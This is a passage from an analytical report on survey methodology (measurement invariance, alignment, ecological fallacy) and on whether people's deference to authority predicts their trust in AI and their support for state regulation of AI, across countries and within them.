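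Partial invariance becomes unwieldy with many countries. Fifty countries make 1,225 pairs to compare on every item. Yang and Ma tried to fit a partial model to their 68 places, but the software never reached a solution.

### Allowing many small differences

In *Bayesian approximate invariance*, the analyst specifies beforehand that each country's loadings and intercepts are probably close to the average for all countries, rather than requiring them to be equal. A number called the *prior variance* sets how close. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, a prior variance of 0.01 means that 95% of the loadings and intercepts should fall within 0.2 of the average. A prior variance of 0.1 widens this to 0.62.

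According to Sokolov, early simulations suggested that a prior variance of 0.05 was harmless, but later ones found that accurate rankings may require 0.005 to 0.01. The method works best when the differences are small and cancel out, as they might if every language had a slightly imperfect word for "regulate". It can give biased averages if a few countries differ a lot, for example because of a serious translation mistake.

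Sokolov tried this method on the three liberal ideas of democracy (free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women), which had failed the test of equal intercepts across 60 countries. The model fitted better with each increase in the prior variance, up to the largest value he tried, 0.1. The countries evidently differed too much for the method to give reliable averages.

### How alignment works

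Alignment suits scales on which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and a few are very different. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe the method they had developed, which works as follows:

1. Fit the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. For the moment, set each country's average attitude to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.
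2. Try other averages and standard deviations. For any values, the two formulas below give loadings and intercepts that fit the data exactly as well as before.
3. Compare every loading and intercept between each pair of countries, and add up a penalty for each gap. The penalty is roughly the square root of the gap.
4. Keep the averages and standard deviations that make the total penalty smallest.

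**New loading = old loading ÷ standard deviation of the attitude**

**New intercept = old intercept − new loading × average attitude**

Because alignment takes the square root of each gap, one large gap adds less to the total penalty than several medium ones. A single gap of 0.9 adds 0.95, while three gaps of 0.3 add 1.64 in total. Minimizing the penalty therefore favors solutions in which a few items have large gaps and the others agree.

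Alignment can recover the hidden difference in the state-control example, where people in country B want 0.3 points less control than people in country A. Country A averages 4.0 on every item, and country B averages 3.7 on approval, 3.7 on withdrawal and 4.6 on "control". The loadings and the spread of attitudes are the same in both countries, so only the intercepts matter. The table shows three of the values the software might try for B's average attitude, with A's set to zero.

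| Average attitude tried for B | Gaps between the intercepts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 | 1.87 |
| −0.3 | 0, 0 and 0.9 | 0.95 |
| +0.6 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0 | 1.90 |

The smallest penalty is at −0.3, which is the right answer. But the same averages would arise if people in B wanted 0.6 points more control and the statements on approval and withdrawal were the faulty ones. Alignment would still give −0.3, which would then be wrong, because the method automates the analyst's preference for blaming as few items as possible. Muthén and Asparouhov warn that if most items share the same bias, the method will identify the unbiased items as the faulty ones.

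### Checking an aligned ranking

Some loadings and intercepts will still differ after alignment. As a rough rule, Muthén and Asparouhov treat the country averages as trustworthy if no more than 25% of these parameters differ. A four-item scale in 20 countries has 160 loadings and intercepts, so up to 40 could differ. Sokolov cites other limits of 20% and 29%.

Above the limit, Muthén and Asparouhov recommend a simulation. The analyst treats the aligned estimates as the true values, generates many artificial surveys from them, and aligns each one. If the resulting country averages correlate at 0.98 or more with the averages used to generate the surveys, the ranking counts as reliable.

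Sokolov's three liberal items needed this check because 101 of their 360 loadings and intercepts (28%) still differed after alignment. The civil rights item had a deviating intercept in 55% of the countries. The averages still passed, with correlations of 0.98 for samples of 500 people per country and 0.99 for larger ones. Alignment therefore allowed a comparison that neither partial invariance nor the Bayesian method had supported. Its estimates of how widely opinions vary within each country were less accurate, largely because of errors for Kuwait and Haiti.

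*Approximate Measurement Invariance of Willingness to Sacrifice for the Environment* analyzed 30 countries, found that 31% of the loadings and intercepts differed between them, and concluded that alignment could not support a valid ranking. This conclusion is stricter than Muthén and Asparouhov's advice, since a scale can exceed their limit on the share that differ and still pass the simulation, as Sokolov's did.

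The simulation starts from the aligned solution, however, so it can't show whether alignment identified the wrong items as biased. Another weakness is that alignment needs most *pairs* of countries to agree, as *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) points out. If five of 20 countries each have a different bias on an item, only a quarter of the countries are affected, but 85 of the 190 pairs (45%) disagree.

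### Trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions

Yang and Ma's re-analysis shows how much these choices can matter. The data came from a study that Cologna and colleagues published in 2025, in which 69,534 people rated scientists on 12 items covering competence, benevolence, integrity and openness. The study ranked countries by the average of all 12 items.

The scale had equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.029 and raised the RMSEA by 0.013, both beyond the limits for comparing many groups. Yang and Ma then used alignment, but in the version closest to the original study it gave acceptable results only for benevolence and openness. Competence could also be aligned when they left out the survey weights, but integrity could not be aligned in any version.

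The first version of Yang and Ma's *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, from January 2026, reported that 62 of the 68 places changed rank. Uruguay moved 15 positions and South Korea 11, while the Democratic Republic of Congo and Cameroon moved 12 and 10 positions in the opposite direction.

Many of the 68 places had similar scores, so even a small change in scoring would shift the ranks of most of them. Sixty-two moved, typically by three ranks, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.971. A revised version from October 2026 also separates two changes that the first version had combined: leaving out six of the 12 items and aligning the other six.

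| Change in scoring | Places that changed rank | Median move | Largest move | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 items to six, without alignment | 62 | 3 | 15 | 0.971 |
| From six items without alignment to six aligned | 36 | 1 | 11 | 0.995 |
| From 12 items to six aligned | 62 | 3 | 15 | 0.971 |

Dropping half the questions therefore caused most of the changes in rank. The shorter set ranks countries only on how benevolent and open scientists seem, while the full set also includes competence and integrity, and a country's rank may really differ between the two. The re-analysis shows that the original ranks are sensitive to the scoring, but it does not show that 62 of them were wrong.

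Some correlations also depended on the analysis. Cologna and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes toward science (roughly, those who put ordinary people's judgement above academics') considered scientists less trustworthy, even after allowing for other attitudes to science. In Yang and Ma's January analysis, the coefficient for this link was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. A negative link between trust in scientists and *social dominance orientation*, a preference for hierarchy between groups, also disappeared in the same models.

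The strongest links remained, with coefficients between 0.58 and 0.69. People still found scientists more trustworthy if they saw benefits in science, trusted its methods, or were willing to make themselves vulnerable by relying on it. The October version also attributes the lost link with populism to the dropped questions, because the coefficients for the two six-item scores did not differ significantly.

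A similar exercise with an AI scale would probably preserve the broad order of countries but cast doubt on small differences in rank, such as whether the country in tenth place wants more state control than the one in 13th. Weak correlations, which are common in research on authority and AI, would be less likely to hold than strong ones.

### Whether the failure is a matter of arithmetic

The methods so far are based on the assumption that a failed test reveals a real problem with the questions. In 2021 Welzel and three colleagues argued that many failures instead result from closed answer scales. Answers can't go beyond the ends of a scale, so in a country where nearly everyone agrees with a statement, the answers can't vary much with anything else.

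Suppose people in two countries are asked two yes-or-no questions, whether the government should inspect AI systems and whether it should be able to ban them. In both countries, a single attitude decides every answer, and everyone who favours bans also favours inspection. In the first country, 50% favour each, and the correlation between the answers is 1. In the second, 90% favour inspection and 50% favour bans, and the correlation is only 0.33. In a standard analysis, the answers would appear much less closely related in the second country, although the same attitude drives them in both.

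In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel and colleagues overlook factor models for ordered answers. Muthén, who helped to develop alignment, co-wrote the reply. Under such a model, the items in the example would be perfectly related in both countries, but the threshold for favouring inspection would be lower in the second. That difference is real, because inspection is more popular there relative to bans.

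This answers the example well, but if 99% of a country's respondents agree with a statement, the model has to estimate the item's loading from the few who don't, so the estimate will be very uncertain.

In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stand by the original argument. They use a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration to argue that the usual signs of failure are inconclusive wherever countries' averages differ widely. They mainly criticize the mainstream version of the test, so a failure under a model for ordered answers would be harder for them to dismiss.

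Their argument shows that arithmetic can make a scale fail the test, but not whether it did in a particular case. The arithmetic may not matter much for opinions on AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, average agreement that AI requires regulation was well below the top of the scale in every country, so answers had plenty of room to vary.

### Judging a measure by its links to other variables

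Welzel also argues that many measures of values are formative, so their items needn't correlate. Sokolov suggests distinguishing formative from reflective measures by asking, among other things, whether one item could replace another and whether the same influences affect all the items.

The authoritarian ideas of democracy look formative by these criteria. A devout person may think that religious leaders should interpret the laws but oppose military rule, while a former soldier may think the opposite. We wouldn't expect someone to hold one of these ideas because they hold the other.

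Support for state control of AI could be a reflective measure if the researcher wants to find a general attitude that makes people favour inspection, licensing and bans alike. It could also be a formative measure that counts the powers people would give the state. In that case, someone who supports only inspection scores one, and a low correlation between the items is not a defect. The count can still mislead if people in one country take "inspection" to mean a friendly visit and people in another take it to mean a police raid.

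Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for calling value measures formative and don't discuss how hard such measures are to validate. Sokolov is more sympathetic to the idea but agrees that researchers need to do more than apply the label.

Welzel's alternative is to check a measure against outside variables. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the items measuring emancipative values can lack any common pattern among individuals even when country averages are strongly linked to other variables. In a reply published by his critic Rudnev (2016) in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars who prize internal coherence discard constructs with such strong links.

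Sokolov's results show both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Countries' average support for religious authorities interpreting the laws correlated at 0.74 with how religious the country was, and average support for the army taking over correlated at 0.80 with political repression. But the two averages also correlated with a general tendency to answer affirmatively, at 0.52 and 0.46 respectively. Sokolov judges that the averages reflect real differences more than error, but notes that people under repressive governments may say what they think the authorities want to hear. That would strengthen the correlation with repression without anyone favouring military rule.

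Meuleman and colleagues argue that correlating scores with an outside variable already assumes the scores are comparable. If two countries' averages may not mean the same thing, it isn't clear what their correlation with repression means. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree with Welzel that relying narrowly on one test can mislead. But they show, with simulations and World Values Survey data, that biased scores can produce the links a theory predicts.

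Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, simulated how unequal intercepts affect correlations between countries. The bias generally made the correlations weaker and less stable, but it inflated them when it ran in the same direction as the attitude and hid them when it ran in the opposite direction. For example, if people everywhere wanted the same amount of state control over AI, but people under intrusive governments cautiously added half a point to their answers, measured support for state control would be highest under those governments. This would match what a researcher might have predicted, but the difference would come from caution.

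Meuleman and colleagues have the stronger argument, though outside links still have some value. A link is good evidence when the likely biases would not also produce it. A correlation between support for state control and government repression fails that standard, because fear of the government could explain it. Fear would be a much less likely explanation if support were instead higher in countries where people had recently suffered a serious AI failure.

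### Treating the failure as information

More recent work seeks an alternative to either following the test or ignoring it. In *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) reject using it as a "gateway test" that only determines whether further analysis is allowed. They want researchers to include the suspected causes of the difference in the model. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* demonstrates this with the habit of agreeing, using a diagram drawn before any analysis to show which variables influence which answers.

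A researcher could do the same with the statement that the government should approve AI systems. If respondents in one country agree with it more than expected from their other answers, the cause might be fear of criticising the state. The researcher could measure that fear in the survey and add it to the model as an influence on this one answer. If the unexplained gap then shrinks, fear probably accounts for some of it.

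Deciding which causes are errors is harder. Fear of an interviewer is a method bias because it changes the answer without changing the opinion. But people might favour government approval because their country licenses medicines well, and that experience is part of why they hold the opinion. Kusano and colleagues argued in 2025 that strict invariance testing risks removing such cultural content along with the bias. Sterner and Goretzko share the concern but doubt that correlations with outside variables can separate cultural content from bias. They add that adjusting a country's total score for its respondents' age or sex doesn't repair a biased item.

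Researchers therefore have to decide what belongs to the construct before they see the results. Otherwise they could accept a difference as cultural or dismiss it as bias depending on whether they like it.

### What each side would allow a researcher to say about AI

Suppose a four-item scale of support for state control of AI passes the test of equal loadings across 30 countries but fails the test of equal intercepts. Suppose also that the countries' average scores correlate at 0.6 with the strictness of their AI laws.

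By Welzel's standard, the researcher could rank the countries and cite the correlation as evidence that the ranking is meaningful. That conclusion would apply only to countries and would not explain why some Germans want more state control than others, especially if the items hardly correlate among individuals.

Meuleman and colleagues would allow fewer claims about country averages but more about people. If loadings were equal, the researcher could ask whether support for state control rises with age more steeply in India than in Germany. Ranking the countries would first require a defensible correction, such as partial invariance with well-chosen anchors or an alignment that passes the simulation check. The correlation of 0.6 could not replace that correction, because strict laws may reflect public demand but may also make people think that supporting state control is the expected answer.

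Researchers who treat the failed test as informative would look for its cause. They might conclude that people in some countries accept state inspection of AI far more readily than state bans, which could be more useful to a regulator than a single ranking of countries.

The researcher can satisfy much of this by publishing the ranking under several methods. If China ranks above Germany with raw averages, partial invariance and alignment, their order doesn't depend on which of these methods is used. If a country ranks fifth by one method and 14th by another, the researcher should report that range. Agreement between methods doesn't rule out a bias that raises all four answers equally.

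These repairs need several items, so they can't be applied to Pew's question on trust in one's own country to regulate AI. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a way to test single questions across cultures. A question with four ordered answers, such as Pew's, has three thresholds between them. A difference in attitude should shift all three together, so a threshold that moves on its own suggests people are using one of the answers differently. But if every threshold moves by the same amount, we can't tell from the answers alone whether people have more trust or just find it easier to say they do.

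## Relating authority attitudes to AI attitudes across countries

Comparing countries is the cheapest way to look for a link between attitudes toward authority and attitudes toward AI. National scores for power distance and democracy are free to download, and researchers can compare them with the results of any international survey on AI. Several researchers have done this and found clear correlations, but almost all of these concern trust in or acceptance of AI. None of the studies uses a tested measure of who people want to control AI.

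### The values that predict trust in AI

Abhishek Sheetal of Hong Kong Polytechnic University trained a model on 554 values and found that respect for authority best predicted a country's trust in AI. *Cultural Antecedents of Trust in AI* (Sheetal, 2024) reports the same results as *A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI*, including the four follow-up studies. Half a year later, *Cultural antecedents of AI trust and adoption* (Zhang, 2025) presented what appears to be the same project, expanded to seven studies with new data from the United States, India, China and Singapore and existing data from 24 countries. The project seems to have no published paper yet, so the public evidence consists of short summaries of talks.

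The model predicted each country's trust in AI from its people's values. A *feature importance analysis* then ranked the values by how much the predictions depended on them. The top-ranked value does not necessarily cause trust. If countries that respect authority also tend to be religious and proud of their nation, a model could rely on any of these values, and slightly different data might change which one ranks first.

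A value could also rank first by chance. Suppose the model was trained on 24 countries, and all 554 values were unrelated to trust in AI and to one another. About 28 of them would still correlate with trust strongly enough to pass the usual 5% test, and the strongest correlation would typically be around 0.6. Real values overlap, so the strongest chance correlation would usually be lower, but ranking first among so many values is still weak evidence on its own. The correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual trust is impressive if Sheetal calculated it for countries left out of the training data, but much less so otherwise.

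Japan may also have had a large influence on the ranking. Sheetal wanted to explain why Japan and South Korea were the least open to AI, while China was the most open of the major economies. In Dentsu's comparison, Japan also came last of 77 countries for wanting greater respect for authority. With few countries, one at the bottom on both measures can produce much of a correlation. Retraining the model without Japan would test this.

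Zhang reports that in the follow-up studies, people who accepted hierarchy trusted AI more because they thought it was fairer than human decision-makers. That belief is a reason to let AI take over decisions from officials, but it isn't a view on who should control AI.

### Democracy and acceptance of AI

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used a simpler method. They compared countries' scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with national averages from an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran the survey in late 2024 and early 2025. The averages covered people's acceptance of AI, how trustworthy they thought it was, and their trust in it, meaning mainly their willingness to rely on it and share information with it.

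The table shows how much each average changes with one more point on the democracy index. Results marked "unclear" could be due to chance. The social controls are the share of women, average age, four measures of education, and income per head. The AI literacy controls are knowledge of AI, confidence in using it, and the share of people with AI training.

| National average | No controls | Social controls | AI literacy controls | Both |
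|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 (unclear) | −0.046 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.093 (unclear) | −0.051 | −0.044 (unclear) |

Without controls, a country five points higher on the democracy index scores 0.67 points lower on acceptance. With all the controls, the difference shrinks to 0.23 points. Trust is the only outcome that loses statistical significance in the full model. Its coefficient is almost the same as the one for acceptance, but its standard error is larger (0.032 instead of 0.018), so the estimate is consistent with either no link or a fairly substantial one.

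Kiss and Rosa-García found a similar pattern with two other democracy indices and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They also left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in case these four were producing the result. The link became stronger, with a coefficient of −0.068 for acceptance after all the controls.

Controlling for AI literacy may be a mistake, however. People who like AI use it more, so acceptance could be a cause of literacy as well as an effect. Two of the literacy measures are also self-reports of knowledge and confidence, so a national habit of giving high ratings would raise both these scores and acceptance. The control might remove part of a real link between democracy and acceptance, or it might remove a bias, and it isn't possible to tell which from national averages.

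It is also unclear whether deference contributes to the link. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people in less democratic countries may be used to opaque decisions, may have learned to defer to authority, or may defend the system they live under. Any of these could make them more tolerant of unexplained decisions by a machine. But the analysis doesn't measure deference, so this is a conjecture.

One of the Democracy Index's five parts covers political culture and draws partly on survey questions about strong leaders and military rule, so a country can score lower partly because its people have authoritarian attitudes. This makes it hard to use the index to separate the effect of a regime from the effect of its citizens' views. The other two indices rely on experts' assessments of rights and institutions and give similar results, which suggests that political culture isn't the whole explanation.

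### Power distance and government readiness

*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.38 between countries' power distance and their governments' readiness to use AI in public services. It compared Hofstede's scores for 61 countries with a readiness index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which is based on 40 indicators. This is the opposite of what we might expect if respect for authority makes a country trust AI and so use it more.

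The link between power distance and readiness disappeared when Komatsu and colleagues included Hofstede's other five cultural dimensions. The standardised coefficient for power distance fell to 0.00, while individualism and long-term orientation (roughly, a preference for perseverance and planning) still predicted readiness. The estimate is fairly precise. A 20-point difference in power distance, about one standard deviation, would go with a difference of at most about three points in readiness in either direction. Readiness scores ranged from 29 to 87.

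Singapore shows that a hierarchical society can have a government that is very well prepared for AI. Its power distance score is 74, compared with 40 for the United States, yet it ranked second in the world for readiness, behind the United States. Komatsu and colleagues point to central planning and a strong public sector as Singapore's route to readiness, and to start-ups and independent research as the American one.

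The analysis didn't control for income, which is a serious omission. Governments need money, engineers and good digital records to use AI, and these are easier to find in rich countries. Rich countries also tend to have lower power distance and higher individualism, so even the two dimensions that still predicted readiness may partly reflect wealth.

### How the findings can all be true

A government can be ready for AI even if its citizens dislike it. Britain could have excellent data centres and a wary public, while a poorer country has an enthusiastic public and ministries that still work on paper. Higher power distance can therefore go with both more public trust in AI and less government readiness, without contradiction.

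Income alone could produce this pattern. If income is the only thing that connects two variables, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with income. In an invented set of countries, income correlates at −0.6 with power distance, 0.7 with government readiness and −0.6 with public acceptance of AI. The correlations for power distance are then:

- with readiness: −0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42
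- with acceptance: −0.6 × −0.6 = 0.36

Power distance goes with less readiness and more acceptance, as in the real studies, although it has no effect on either.

Flanders and Nungsari provide evidence against a simple link between attitudes toward authority and acceptance of AI. They sorted 24 countries into three groups by their people's values, without using any answers about AI. They then compared the share of people in each group who thought AI was good for humanity, counting only those who answered "good" or "bad".

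| Group of countries | Notable values | Chose "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | Low optimism about science, low secularism | 65.7% |
| Ten countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru | High priority for authority, obedience and punishment | 57.3% |
| Ten countries, including Canada, Japan and Sweden | Low priority for authority, obedience and punishment | 61.0% |

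The middle group is the least favourable to AI of the three. If respect for authority made countries favourable to AI, this group would be more favourable than the last one. The first group had the most favourable view of AI but the least optimism about science, even though such optimism was the best predictor of a favourable view among individuals across the whole survey.

The result may partly reflect who gave an opinion. The percentages exclude people who hadn't heard of AI, and Flanders and Nungsari warn that this leaves a more select group in Indonesia and Egypt. If Egyptians who have heard of AI are mostly educated city dwellers, their enthusiasm is weak evidence about Egypt as a whole. The result also measures views on whether AI is good for humanity, which may differ from the trust that Sheetal's model predicted.

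### Too many explanations for 47 countries

To separate the effect of culture from those of regime and income, researchers need countries where the three don't go together, such as rich autocracies or poor countries with little respect for authority. There are few such countries, and adding controls to a regression doesn't make up for the shortage.

Adding social controls to Kiss and Rosa-García's model raised the share of variation in acceptance it explains from 49% to 78%. A better fit normally makes estimates more precise, but the standard error of the democracy estimate rose from 0.021 to 0.029, a sign that democracy overlaps heavily with income, age and education. The full model already has 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so a few more controls could make it fit the peculiarities of individual countries.

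Kiss and Rosa-García tested one cultural measure, individualism, which scores how far a society puts personal autonomy above loyalty to the group. Democracy still predicted lower acceptance and trustworthiness in the 42 countries with data. This makes it less likely that individualism explains the whole pattern, but individualism isn't the same as rejecting authority. They considered Hofstede's dimensions, which include power distance, but too few of their countries had scores. They therefore didn't test power distance, the cultural explanation that matters most for the authority hypothesis.

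Another possible explanation is how much people trust one another. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) matched the Melbourne and KPMG survey with the World Values Survey for 38 countries and found that people tend to trust AI more where they trust each other less (a correlation of −0.346). The article's interpretation is that AI substitutes for people and institutions that seem unreliable. This fits Zhang's finding about fairness quite well, and it could explain high trust in AI without reference to respect for authority.

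But interpersonal trust accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI and tends to be lower in poor countries. This study and the one on democracy also use the same AI survey. If people in some countries gave inflated answers about AI, both studies would be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate surveys.

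Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, offers an explanation based on institutions. People in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries rely on formal institutions when they deal with strangers, while people elsewhere rely more on family, friends and neighbours. Howell asks whether rich democracies were wary of AI in a 2023 survey of 31 countries because it was largely unregulated at the time. If so, trust in AI should have risen in Europe, relative to similar countries without such a law, as the EU's AI Act came into force. Testing this prediction would take repeated surveys in the same countries, because data from a single year can't show whether trust changed.

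People who distrust AI because nobody regulates it presumably want someone to regulate it, so a country could score low on acceptance of AI and high on support for state control for the same reason.

### When averages point the wrong way

Even if a country-level link between deference to authority and views on who should control AI had nothing to do with income or regime, it wouldn't show that deferential people hold those views. Inferring this from country averages would be an ecological fallacy, because the relationship among individuals can differ from the relationship among averages.

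Each of three invented countries has three inhabitants, who rate their deference to authority and their support for state control of AI from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is deference and the second is support.

| Country | Least deferential person | Middle person | Most deferential person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
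| C | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 4 | 6, 5 |

Average deference in the three countries is 2, 4 and 6, and average support for state control is 3, 4 and 5. Average support therefore rises by half a point for each extra point of average deference, even though within every country support falls by a full point for each extra point of deference.

This could easily happen if companies ran most AI systems in all three countries. Deferential people would leave the companies alone, while rebellious people would want the state to regulate them. If country C also had a long tradition of licensing new technology, everyone there would be used to the idea, and support would start from a higher level. A minister in country C who saw only the averages might then expect the most obedient citizens to support an AI law, when they would be the least in favour of it.

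Analyzing all nine people together without accounting for their countries doesn't solve the problem. Support then rises by 0.2 points for each point of deference, but this figure measures neither the positive link between countries nor the negative link within them, because it mixes the two.

Howell reports a real reversal of this kind for education. More educated people trust AI more than their compatriots do, but countries with more educated populations trust it less. Country scores cannot show whether a similar reversal occurs with authority attitudes.

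### How much of the difference lies between countries

People's values vary more within countries than between them. In a separate analysis of 558 studies based on Hofstede's framework, Taras and colleagues found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries and 20% was between them. For attitudes toward AI, the share between countries may be even smaller. Bautista and colleagues estimate it at 5 to 7%.

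In 2011, the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared three large international data sets and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter. Only conformity values, which include obedience, seemed like good candidates for values that people share within a country but that differ between countries. Countries might therefore differ more in deference to authority than in most other values.

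These shares limit how much a link between countries can tell us about people. The correlation across everyone in a survey, whatever their country, has two parts:

**Overall correlation = √(D × S) × correlation between country averages + √((1 − D) × (1 − S)) × correlation within countries**

D is the share of the variance in deference that lies between countries, and S is the same share for the attitude toward AI. If D is 0.20 and S is 0.06, √(DS) is 0.11 and √((1 − D)(1 − S)) is 0.87. Even a strong correlation of 0.7 between country averages then adds only 0.08 to the overall correlation. If deference and AI attitudes were unrelated within countries, knowing how deferential someone is would barely help us predict their view of AI.

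A correlation of just −0.09 within countries would also be enough to bring the overall correlation down to zero. The conclusion hardly changes if deference varies more between countries than other values do. With D at 0.40, the country averages would still add only 0.11 to the overall correlation.

Country comparisons are useful for asking what a government can do, because politics happens in countries. If one public is ten points more favourable to state control than another, its government faces a different situation, even though most of the disagreement is among its own citizens. This argument doesn't help establish whether deference makes people want state control.

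### Power distance in the seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did measure who people want to oversee AI. The table shows its results on who should write the rules next to Hofstede's power distance scores. The results are in percentage points, and a positive number means people chose government proposals more often than firms' proposals.

| Country | Power distance | Preference for government over firms |
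|---|---|---|
| China | 80 | 10.5 |
| India | 77 | 1.6 (unclear) |
| Brazil | 69 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 49 | −3.0 (unclear) |
| United States | 40 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 35 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 5.2 |

From top to bottom, the numbers in the last column fall at first and then rise again. They should fall steadily if high power distance led people to prefer government control. China fits the hypothesis, but India has almost the same power distance and no clear preference. Germany and Britain have the lowest power distance of the seven and the strongest preference for government after China.

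The correlation between the two columns is 0.03. Without China, it is −0.60, which would mean that support for government control is lower in countries with more power distance. Neither figure is reliable. With seven countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.03 figure is about −0.74 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent.

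China's position is also hard to interpret because it is the only one of the seven countries under one-party rule. The experiment therefore can't separate any effect of its high power distance from any effect of its regime.

Some of the power distance scores are doubtful too. IBM's original surveys didn't cover mainland China, so China's score comes from later work. South Africa's score describes white South Africans under apartheid, a small and privileged minority, while Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed the wider population in 2025. If the whole population's score were higher, South Africa would move closer to Brazil in the table, and the fall from China to Brazil would look more like an exception.

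Adding a second explanation could reconcile the authority hypothesis with these results, but two explanations that apply to different countries can fit almost any set of seven results. For example, the Chinese may choose government out of deference, while Germans and Britons may choose it because their states are competent.

Researchers would need about 47 countries, as many as Kiss and Rosa-García had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between power distance and support for government control, before adjusting for income or regime. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85.

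## Relating authority attitudes to AI preferences within countries

A large sample from one country is enough to show whether deferential people want AI controlled differently than their compatriots do. Researchers have studied related questions in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Israel. The British study is the closest to this test because it compared a scale of authoritarian attitudes with views on regulating AI. Its results are slight evidence against the authority hypothesis.

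### Authoritarian attitudes and support for AI laws

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, related views on AI regulation to political attitudes among 2,979 people in the UK. Their libertarian-authoritarian scale uses six statements about obedience at school, obeying the law, criminal sentences, the death penalty, censorship and traditional values. Respondents also picked, from a list of eight measures, any that would make them more comfortable with AI. Among the most authoritarian third, 67% picked laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest, compared with 77% of the most libertarian third. The figures for assurance from a government regulator were 54% and 58%.

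Sippy and colleagues then controlled for left-right views, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education. Each extra point toward the authoritarian end of the scale multiplied the odds of picking laws by 0.81. From the overall figure of 72%, that is a fall to about 68%. The link with picking a regulator disappeared (coefficient 0.01, standard error 0.05).

If deference made people want a powerful state to control AI, authoritarian respondents should have picked both measures more often. But the question was about comfort, and people who already trust the police with AI may not need a law to feel comfortable. Authoritarian respondents may also have ticked fewer boxes in general. Only 50% of them named speed as a benefit of large language models, compared with 62% of the libertarian third, even though the authoritarian respondents rated these models more favourably overall.

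Respondents to the same survey rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. The table shows the benefit rating minus the concern rating, a difference that can range from −3 to +3.

| Use of AI | Libertarian third | Authoritarian third | Change per point on the scale, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.52 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
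| Assessing loan risk | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.21 |
| Large language models | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.10 |
| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 (unclear) |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.05 (unclear) |
| Driverless cars | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.17 |

Authoritarian attitudes made the most difference where an institution uses AI to check up on people. They made no clear difference to views on using AI to detect cancer, where it takes on part of a respected professional's job. This pattern looks more like support for enforcement than deference to machines. An earlier study by Asbrock and colleagues, summarised in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, similarly found that authoritarianism had a strong positive link with attitudes toward AI surveillance but only a small one with attitudes toward AI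 in autonomous vehicles.

Some of the link with facial recognition may come from the scale's statements on punishment, not from those on obedience.

### Cultural values and government regulation

Americans' values also help to predict whether they want the government to regulate AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults online in May 2021, well before ChatGPT. They measured four values with four items each:

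- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups
- aversion to risk in general
- scepticism about technology

Respondents then said whether AI should be used, carefully managed, and regulated by the government. A model with direct links from the four values explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, compared with 8% without those links. Expected benefits from AI mattered far less, since the model still explained 19% without direct links from them.

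The increase from 8% to 20% reflects all four values together, so it doesn't show how much egalitarianism contributes. Individualism also overlaps with the outcome, since people who dislike government interference will probably dislike government regulation of AI. And egalitarianism isn't the opposite of deference. Marta, the invented nurse, could want rich and poor patients treated alike and still expect them to obey the doctor. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that their scales don't measure hierarchy as a separate value.

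Their results are still some evidence against the idea that people who like hierarchy like AI. Egalitarians supported the use of AI more than others did, perhaps because they think automated systems weaken social hierarchies. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of both AI use and government regulation of it.

### Letting AI replace politicians

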